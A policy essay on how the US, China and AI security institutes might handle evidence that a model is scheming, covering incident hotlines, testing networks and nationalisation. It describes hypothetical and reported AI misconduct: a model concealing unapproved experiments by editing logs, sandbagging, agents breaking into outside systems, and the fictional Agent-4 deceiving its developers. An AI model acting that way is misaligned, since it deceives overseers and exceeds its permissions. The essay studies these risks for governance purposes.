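Suppose an American AI company is using an unreleased model for its own research. For five weeks, the model runs unapproved experiments and edits the logs to hide them. An engineer notices discrepancies in the computing records, and staff shut the model down the same day. They find that it never reached an outside system or copied its weights. The company tells the US government. Should Washington notify Beijing?

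The channel described in *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, would almost certainly not carry a warning about scheming. Governments would report an incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. The proposal doesn't specify whose losses count, so the case could still qualify because of what the model's computing cost. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, 200 chips running for three weeks cost $201,600. The report would then depend on the computing bill rather than the deception. The proposal also gives governments 48 hours from the incident to report it, which suits a crash or a blackout. If the 48 hours began when the model first hid something, they ended more than four weeks before anyone knew.

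Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. With the model switched off, the case doesn't meet that definition. But they count loss of control among the risks the two countries share, and they want regular exchanges outside emergencies. American officials could raise the case in those exchanges.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado apply eight tests to an incident in order. This incident passes the first two because AI caused it and the model was not for military use. The third test sends three kinds of incident straight to an international response before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the escape or theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control.

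Whether the laboratory lost control depends on the definition. It could stop the model throughout, but for five weeks it did not know what the model was doing. Gomez and Machado acknowledge that the definitions of loss of control are weak, so two honest officials could reach opposite answers.

If the officials take the narrower meaning, they next consider whether the event belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm was, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it did irreversible damage abroad. A single contained case meets none of these tests. It does fit the last test well, which covers near misses that reveal a poorly controlled risk relevant to other developers. The result is an alert. In the full paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), an alert calls for sharing information or offering support without a coordinated international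 response.

| Design | What triggers a notice | The five-week case |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent's description | A serious incident involving a country's own models | Washington decides |
| Harm-based reporting system | Deaths, serious injuries, large losses or disrupted infrastructure | No, unless wasted computing counts as a loss |
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | No urgent notice, but officials could raise it in a routine exchange |
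| Gomez and Machado | Loss of developer control, severe harm that spreads, or a revealing near miss | An alert at least, and full escalation if five weeks of concealment counts as lost control |
| Godek and Elmgren | Whatever the two governments agree to define as an incident | Undecided, though it suits routine sharing and later review |

The answers would differ more if the model had copied its weights to a rented server abroad. Gomez and Machado's third test would then call for immediate escalation. Elmgren and Koh would probably want an urgent notice too, since the uncontrolled spread of weights is one of their examples. The harm-based system would still require nothing until somebody got hurt or lost money.

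Gomez and Machado object to rules of that kind because the developer who sees the first sign of trouble often cannot see the harm that follows. The objection is stronger for scheming, where the model may be trying to hide that harm.

A low threshold could also produce too many notices. The cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British institute disclosed in the summer of 2026 would have produced roughly ten, which a small office could handle. But if a government forwarded all 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, the other side would stop reading the notices. The near-miss test needs a further condition, perhaps that the model was among its developer's most capable or that its concealment got past the developer's own monitoring. The five-week case would meet both conditions.

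Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event as Chan, hoped the talks would produce a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders or might do so. The five-week case is neither fast-moving nor cross-border. It would be much better suited to the technical exchanges he also suggested, on loss of control and on models that behave differently once they recognise a test. News of scheming may therefore be more likely to travel through the exchange of testing practice that Bessent described than through the alert line.

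### The line to Moscow

People have likened the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a line for typed messages between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on it in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed them how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Ruhl recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington had been handing urgent messages to a telegraph runner and hoping he would deliver them promptly.

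Leaders first relied on the hotline between Washington and Moscow during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards it were going to investigate, not to join the war. An AI incident channel would likewise let a government explain its conduct before a rival misreads it. The hotline achieved less after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, because sending a message quickly doesn't make it true. President Jimmy Carter used the line to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly disputed.

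The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but took eight more years to agree on what sort of accident they had to report. Under their 1971 agreement, each had to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Ruhl recommends an AI version, which could also cover notice of major training runs. It would be useful for this version to include unexplained incidents too, because a laboratory may know that a model edited its logs months before it knows why. If the rule covered only established scheming, a government could delay its warning until the model's motive was settled.

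### Unanswered calls

Washington and Beijing set up a hotline in 1998 and a separate defence line in 2008. Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. According to Elmgren and Koh, China also left the defence line unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. Even when both sides want to talk, a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice.

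The Belgrade case is the closest parallel to a warning about a scheming model, because the Americans were calling about their own mistake. President Bill Clinton wanted to apologise, but President Jiang Zemin did not take his call for about a week.

Elmgren and Koh explain the silences mainly as politics, since refusing to talk is an easy way for Beijing to show anger. If they are right, the AI channel is most likely to fail when relations are worst, and its link to the trade talks means that a dispute over something like a new chip rule could also disrupt it. They recommend keeping the channel civilian, narrow and in regular use. The record only partly supports the case for a civilian channel. After Pelosi's visit, Beijing suspended talks on climate change as well as military ones, and it cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren take as their model.

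Ruhl puts more weight on habit. The missile crisis gave the Americans and Soviets a shared culture of using their hotline, and Washington and Beijing have never had a scare that did the same for them. If he is right, that is a reason to run drills and exchange routine messages. In the late 1980s Washington and Moscow opened risk reduction centres, whose staff exchanged routine notifications around the clock. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notifications required by the New START nuclear treaty, but it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement, which both countries wanted despite their other disputes.

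Western scholars often add that lower-level Chinese officials cannot speak for the country until its leaders have settled on a position. If so, a channel that requires a conversation will stall when the warning is most urgent. A standard written notice avoids part of the problem, because a duty officer can receive it without answering. The harm-based proposal lists items that such a notice might cover, including the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it and what will happen next. The entry on containment would be the hardest to fill in honestly if the model had hidden its actions.

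Some Chinese officials have objected to crisis hotlines, comparing them to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver to speed. They were referring to American ships and aircraft near China's coast, but Beijing might also see a line for reporting AI accidents as permission for American laboratories to keep racing, particularly while Trump resists strong regulation.

Beijing does not always refuse such calls. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly used the defence line to reassure his counterpart, who took the call. The message addressed a fear the Chinese side already had. A warning about scheming would have the same advantage if Chinese developers had seen similar behaviour in their own models. The advantage would be much smaller if the warning arrived in the same week as a new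 export rule.

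## What can the network of AI security institutes do?

Each government would use the incident channel to report on its own country's models. A warning would be easier to believe if a third government had also tested the model. AI security institutes exist to do that kind of testing, and ten governments, including the United States but not China, already cooperate through the institute network.

### Ten members and a new name

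The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

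AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guide for outside testers, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July. The guide covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full ability, record what happened and make results easier to compare, for example between Korea and Britain. But it is mainly about measuring ability, and scheming depends on what a model chooses to do when it thinks nobody is watching. Members plan to write about AI agents next, which would be more relevant to scheming.

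None of the network's first three joint exercises, held between late 2024 and mid-2025, tested for scheming, such as whether a model deceives its developer or resists human control. In the first, members tested one of Meta's open-weight models on general knowledge, ability in different languages and whether it made up facts, and learned that small differences in set-up could change the scores. In the second, they tested two models for harmful answers in ten languages and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. The third covered agents leaking private information, committing fraud or helping with hacking.

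Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for scheming on its own. *Investigating models for misalignment* reports on its tests of two released Claude models and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute also tests whether models can copy themselves and whether they can "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. So at least one member of the network knows how to look for scheming, but the members have no shared test for it.

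### Who speaks for China?

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 around an AI summit in Paris. It is an alliance of existing bodies, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory has tested 18 models, and its tests covered deception. The association mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, while its members do the testing. There is no public sign that Chinese companies give the association unreleased models to examine. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, is a separate research body.

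A British official with evidence of scheming would therefore know whom to contact in China. But that contact could not order a test of a Chinese company's model or speak for the ministries that would decide what to do. The association might still be useful, because its scientists could judge the evidence and explain it to Chinese officials who would distrust a foreigner.

If China joined the network, other members would probably share less about their methods, and Washington would probably object. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should explain what they tested and how, but withhold datasets on weapons and hacking. The network's guide is already public, and the same rule could let Chinese testers join some of the work without joining the network.

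### What an institute can do with a finding

If the British institute, AISI, found that an unreleased American model was hiding its actions from its developer, AISI would have the model only because the developer had agreed to provide it. That access can be better than a customer's, since AISI can switch off some of the filters that block dangerous behaviour. But a developer can choose which version to provide and when, and it might withhold its next model from an institute that embarrassed it.

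AISI could not stop the company from releasing the model, and few other institutes could. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers places that host no leading AI developer but matter as markets or regulators. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies are in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on their findings. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The EU is also the network member with the clearest power to intervene, because its AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. That power covers the European market, so it would do little about a model that an American company uses only internally.

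AISI would also have to decide what to keep secret. It says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and research aims. Company secrets would further limit what it could disclose. There is no published rule on whether an institute may tell a foreign government about a fault in another country's model, or must ask the developer first.

UK AISI's response to its own incident in July shows how it acts when it is free to speak. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the site where its agents had attacked a software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and arranged to discuss an outside review with METR. It named both companies' models, admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider giving agents open internet access, and published while it was still unsure what the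 agents had believed. Its announcement does not mention notifying the network or a foreign government, although publication informed them all at the same time.

That case was easier than a hidden fault in a company's unreleased model. AISI needed nobody's permission to investigate because the agents had run on its own systems, and it had people to warn because outsiders had been affected. Most of the evidence of a hidden fault would belong to the company.

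The British institute can at least reach its own government quickly. According to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), it now belongs to a taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister. On 29 November its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The letter, quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), was a general warning and made no allegation about a particular model. Burnham asked the institute to publish it the next day.

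France's institute advises testers with limited time to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. Governments have not yet followed this advice, and none has said publicly what evidence of scheming would lead it to seek a pause. Until one does, an institute can report that a model deceived its testers in, say, 12 out of 400 runs, but ministers will have to argue about whether that is enough to justify a pause.

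### The American institute and its Chinese models

The American institute has moved furthest from its original purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* says its new duties include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Lutnick promised that the government would not regulate models. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence".

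President Trump's AI plan also told the institute to evaluate Chinese models. The first results came in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The institute also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and as proof that American AI dominates.

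Later tests covered more Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4. The institute placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). The published findings mostly concern ability, price, security and political bias, so Beijing could not use them to determine whether a Chinese model was scheming.

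In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is much drier than the DeepSeek announcement. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. An official in Beijing could reasonably read these results as evidence that American models are the greater danger.

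The institute's mandate makes such results harder for Beijing to accept, because even a good test can fail to persuade a reader who suspects the tester's motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese model has a hidden fault. The official expects the American institute to report the fault 90% of the time if it exists, and to report one 60% of the time even if it doesn't, because reporting faults in Chinese models suits Washington. A report should then raise the official's estimate only to about 27%. If the official expected a neutral tester to catch real faults equally often but make a false report only 15% of the time, the same report from that tester would raise the estimate to 60%.

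The Chinese government would find it easier to believe the American institute if it reported scheming in an American model, but the institute's duty to promote American AI would give it a reason to withhold such a finding. Even so, the institute has continued to show interest in accidents, issuing advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

### Scientists who already talk to each other

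Scientists from both countries have another way to compare evidence. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in 2023 and have brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton with Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also proposed that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross such limits, which would cover much scheming. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

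These scientists cannot open a company's files or commit their governments to anything. But a Chinese minister who doubted an American warning could ask a Chinese scientist who knew the Americans involved. That could be quicker than a formal inspection and would not reveal anyone's secrets. It would work only if the company had let the Western scientists see the evidence.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has a more official connection to China. The Chinese government nominated Zeng Yi to the advisory panel, whose members committed to sharing and promoting the report's findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*. The report is a good place to judge whether a published finding has held up, but it is too slow for urgent warnings. Its contributors also work mainly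 from public research, so they would probably not learn of scheming in an unreleased model.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's November report calls for countries to coordinate safety tests and connect their incident reporting. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report lists deception and loss of control among the catastrophic risks, but treats misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing. A warning about scheming would therefore have to compete for attention with harms that officials can already see.

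### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Burnham wants Britain to use its experience with testing to play a diplomatic role. In September he said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China, together with AISI's expertise, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and both the United States and China are members.

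The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for Burnham's proposed agreement. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last is about using AI for good and keeping it away from bad actors. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit in mid-December.

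The second and third guardrails would help most with scheming, because they would require companies to report it and let outsiders examine it. Britain doesn't yet require either. It intends to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense if companies would leave a country with strict rules, but it also means Burnham is asking other governments to agree to duties he has not imposed at home.

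*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that the United States, which hosts this year's G20, would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The next day the G20 issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is about productivity and industrial growth. Even so, Trump and Xi could both sign the first guardrail without changing anything, because neither has defined human control.

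| Route | Does China take part? | Can it examine unreleased models? | What it could do with evidence of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | No | Some members can, if developers agree | Repeat a test and compare results |
| China's association | Yes | No public sign of it | Assess foreign evidence for Chinese officials |
| Scientists' dialogues | Yes | No | Vouch for a finding |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | Judge published evidence months later |
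| Manchester Compact | Only if Beijing signs | Its independent experts might | Make developers report and allow checks |

### Do only the two powers matter?

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to take part. Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, is more doubtful about what other countries can achieve. He argues that Washington regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity and will not let international agreements bind it. He thinks governments other than the United States and China should focus on how people use AI, because they have little influence over how companies build it.

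Network members with large markets may have some leverage over AI developers, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. A company can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for European regulators, so a strict European rule need not make the model safer elsewhere. But some of the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Access to these markets gives governments little leverage if the scheming model is one that its developer never sells.

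The better argument for a broker is that the American and Chinese governments each have reasons to doubt the other's evidence. A third country could run the same scenarios on American and Chinese models and publish both results. But researchers at Chatham House, also cited by Schwab and colleagues, think that meaningful cooperation will be possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If they are right, the institutes' work now is mostly preparation, and a tested procedure would be very useful in the week after a crisis.

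Britain may not look neutral enough to Beijing. It tests Chinese models jointly with the Americans, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on American companies for the models it studies. Washington showed in June that it could cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July, presumably with the US government's permission. Singapore might be more acceptable. It belongs to the network, has close ties with the United States and China, and in 2025 hosted researchers from both countries who agreed on priorities for safety research. But it would have the same difficulty obtaining American models.

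Difficulty getting access to models would also bias what any outside tester found. A broker that tested whatever models it could get would examine China's open-weight models more thoroughly than the American models behind the incidents of 2026, and Beijing would have reason to object.

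## Would governments take AI development over instead of pausing it?

A national government can take an AI model away from the company that built it, and evidence that the model was scheming would give officials two reasons to do so. It would show that the company could not control its own system, and that the system was capable enough to fool experts, which would make it valuable to an army or a spy agency. An official who draws both conclusions may want to move the work to a secure government site and continue it there.

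Nate Soares hoped for a different reaction, telling Ortutay and colleagues after the Hugging Face break-in that "a lot can change when the national security community starts to notice" a serious threat. But that community also buys AI models and wants the best ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the break-in on OpenAI's managers, and a government that shares his view could replace them instead of pausing development.

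An example from Katzke and Futerman illustrates how a warning could lead a government to take over AI development. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence (an AI that vastly outperforms people at almost everything) if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If evidence of scheming then raises the 10% to 30%, holding back becomes the better choice. But if officials believe that military security would cut the risk to 15%, building under government control looks better than holding back, so the warning would lead them to take over the project rather than stop it.

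That belief would be only partly justified. Guards, isolated networks and background checks make it harder for spies to steal a model and for a model to escape, but they do not reveal what the model is trying to do.

### From reporting rules to ownership

Nationalisation can be hard (state ownership) or soft (state direction without ownership). *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), an analysis from the research group Convergence Analysis, lists thirteen sets of tools that the American government could use, ranging from reporting duties to a full buyout.

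| Step | Tools | Precedents | Use on American AI developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing inside | Reporting duties, government tests, resident inspectors | Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants | Voluntary testing |
| Vetting staff | Security clearances, limits on travel | Defence contractors, the Manhattan Project | No general rule |
| Controlling access | Export controls, emergency economic powers, licences | Controls on exporting cryptography | A sudden order against two Anthropic models in June |
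| Directing work | Contracts, orders under the Defense Production Act, joint management committees | The War Industries Board of the First World War | Defence contracts, and a reported threat to use the act |
| Classifying research | Secrecy rules, state ownership of inventions | Stealth aircraft | Secret government tests of hacking ability |
| Owning | Minority stakes, shares with a veto, full purchase | General Motors in 2009, Conrail in 1976 | Interest from President Trump in taking stakes |

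Governments need not take these steps in order. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a president can change export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without the approval from Congress that nationalising a company would require. A president in a hurry would therefore start with the middle steps.

On 12 June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the export control order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for all customers. The order did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and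 Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without ever explaining them.

Washington can force a model off the market within hours. But no federal rule requires a company to tell the government that a model is scheming, so officials might not know that they should use this power. An order of this kind is also poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally, because it would keep foreign staff from working with the model but leave it running.

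The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government more control over companies by letting the president make them put government orders first. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. The government could use the act to support a pause by forcing companies to disclose what they know, or to support a race by forcing them to build what it wants.

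### How Beijing directs its laboratories

China already has strong control over its AI developers without owning most of them. The June 2026 Cairo Review article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "state steering". Beijing requires companies to register their models, reviews their cybersecurity and data handling, and influences who gets computing power. It also buys their services, pairs them with state-owned companies and passes instructions through the Communist Party.

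The article argues that a formal takeover could hurt Beijing. Chinese laboratories depend on young engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a nationalised laboratory might lose its best people and fall behind even with plenty of state computing power. The article lists a major safety incident among the events that could bring harsher measures, but predicts that even then Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, more party officials inside the company and compulsory government access.

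If Beijing found a scheming model, it could therefore order the developer to stop, or to continue in secret, without publicly changing the company's status. Foreign governments watching for a formal takeover might miss such an order.

### Is a government project likely, and is one needed?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that Washington will bring AI development into a government-led project by 2027 or 2028, once officials grasp what superintelligence could do. He thinks the country needs such a project because a private company can't keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and because the head of a start-up shouldn't control so powerful a weapon. He also argues that a secure project with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to work on safety.

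His last argument is the best one for a government takeover after a model is found to be scheming. A company with an American competitor a few weeks behind it can hardly stop for six months to find out why its model lied, but a single national project two years ahead of China could. That depends on the lead, though. If the project's leaders thought China was catching up, they would face the same pressure as the company.

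Cheng and Katzke doubt that the United States would fully nationalise its leading AI developers. Buying them would be extremely expensive and start long legal fights, and American policymakers tend to credit private competition for their country's lead. The government could get the control it wants through softer tools, or "soft nationalisation". Cheng and Katzke also expect that the United States will not slow AI development without an agreement that includes China, so soft nationalisation would not usually mean a pause.

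A commenter on their analysis objects that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as an ordinary technology. The commenter argues that if the government became very worried about superintelligence, and about misaligned models in particular, it would find a way past the legal obstacles. Cheng and Katzke reply that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that officials may want control over only a few uses. Their reply works well for hacking and weapons, where a government can restrict one use of a model and leave the rest alone, but less well for scheming, because a model that hides its aims is a problem in every use.

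One of Cheng and Katzke's hypothetical scenarios ends in hard nationalisation. In 2035 a biotechnology start-up finds that its AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the company, keeps the technology for itself and bans everyone else from similar research. If a government took over an AI developer after evidence that a model was scheming, it could easily do so in the same way, and a rival would not see that as a pause.

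### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state project would cause the dangers it is supposed to prevent. They reason from the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's case, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, because it could make their nuclear weapons useless. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war. If spies could steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the original Manhattan Project, the rivals would have less need to attack, but the American lead would disappear.

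A project that got past its rivals could still lose control of its AI. Rivals could match a gradual improvement, so only a very sudden jump in ability would give one state a decisive advantage. A sudden jump would also leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the AI. A project that kept control would give a few officials or executives enough power to overthrow the democracy they were defending. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma because of these dangers.

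Evidence of scheming would make the trap worse. It raises the chance that the project loses control, and it gives rivals a second reason to interfere, because they would fear the project's failure as well as its success.

The cases for and against a government project both largely depend on whether very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it could, because nobody could test such an attack in real conditions and the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, a government project would threaten China less, but the United States would also have less need of one.

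Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a US government takeover of AI development, presented as part of a race with China, could prompt China to start racing.

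### Keeping the peace by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that comes close to dominance. A worried state would begin by spying on the project, then corrupt its training runs with covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The three authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep the peace because no state would openly bid for dominance knowing how its rivals would respond. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite these attacks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

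Government-run AI projects give rivals a reason to act, since a project that succeeds could let its government dominate them and one that loses control could harm everyone. If Beijing learned that an American project was continuing to develop a scheming model, it would have a justification for sabotage that other countries might accept. Fear of sabotage could persuade Washington to stop.

Relying on this has several problems. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not an improvement in the software inside it, so a rival might strike too early or too late. Scheming would also make it harder to tell who was to blame. If a training run failed and its records had been altered, engineers might blame Chinese hackers for what their own model did, and Washington might retaliate for an attack that never happened. A real cyberattack could be worse, because it might disable the monitoring that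 kept a dangerous model contained.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three groups. A state can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals through openness and shared technology. A secret government project would tend to hide its facilities and threaten retaliation. Only reassurance would also help a rival find out whether the project had a scheming model and how the project was responding.

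### One committee, two endings

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a government facing this decision. An American company, OpenBrain, uses its model Agent-4 to do most of its AI research, and a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Tools that read its internal activity detect thoughts about deception, and the model gets better at safety research when the team adds random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. When a whistleblower goes to the press, the White House sets up an oversight committee of officials and company executives, so the government takes partial control before anyone decides whether to stop.

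In one ending, the committee thinks the evidence is too circumstantial to justify losing the lead. The company retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs fade and keeps using it. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, the American and Chinese systems arrange a sham treaty, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

In the other ending, the committee cuts off the channel through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Investigators then catch the model lying and shut it down, and the company goes back to older, weaker models and builds new ones whose reasoning people can follow. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its American competitors' computers, so the United States can slow down for a while and still stay ahead. Humanity survives, but a handful of people on the committee end up with enormous power.

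In both endings, the same committee has the same evidence, but its members weigh an uncertain finding against a short lead differently. State control gives them the power to stop, but nothing in the scenario suggests that it also makes them cautious. The scenario is fiction and its two-month gap is invented, but by one measure the real gap in late 2026 was about three months. Real laboratories are also tempted to retrain a model until the warning signs fade.

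### What Washington did in 2026

The US government took more control over AI developers in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to scheming. Early in the year the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let its models take part in mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, making it the first American AI company to receive that label, according to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026). Claw Times, summarising a report in The Atlantic, says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, reportedly to make the company hand over its technology on the government's terms.

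The Pentagon wanted the developer to impose fewer limits. A government that can impose a pause could also end one by making the same threat to a company that withheld a model for scheming, particularly if officials thought the company was exaggerating the danger.

On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that sets up voluntary government testing. A developer may give officials access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of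 AI Models*. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary scheme.

The program would be poor at detecting scheming. Its classified tests, which the National Security Agency runs, measure how good a model is at hacking, so the program would not cover a deceptive model with ordinary hacking skills. Thirty days is also short, because developers took months to notice that summer's incidents in their own records.

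The US government responded more forcefully to its concern about Fable 5 than to the Hugging Face break-in. In June, it suspected a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and issued an order that took two products off the market the same evening. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI itself decided what to pause. There is no public sign that Washington considered taking control of OpenAI or its models. The most likely explanation is that officials saw the first case as a foreign threat, which export controls are designed for, and the second as a company's accident.

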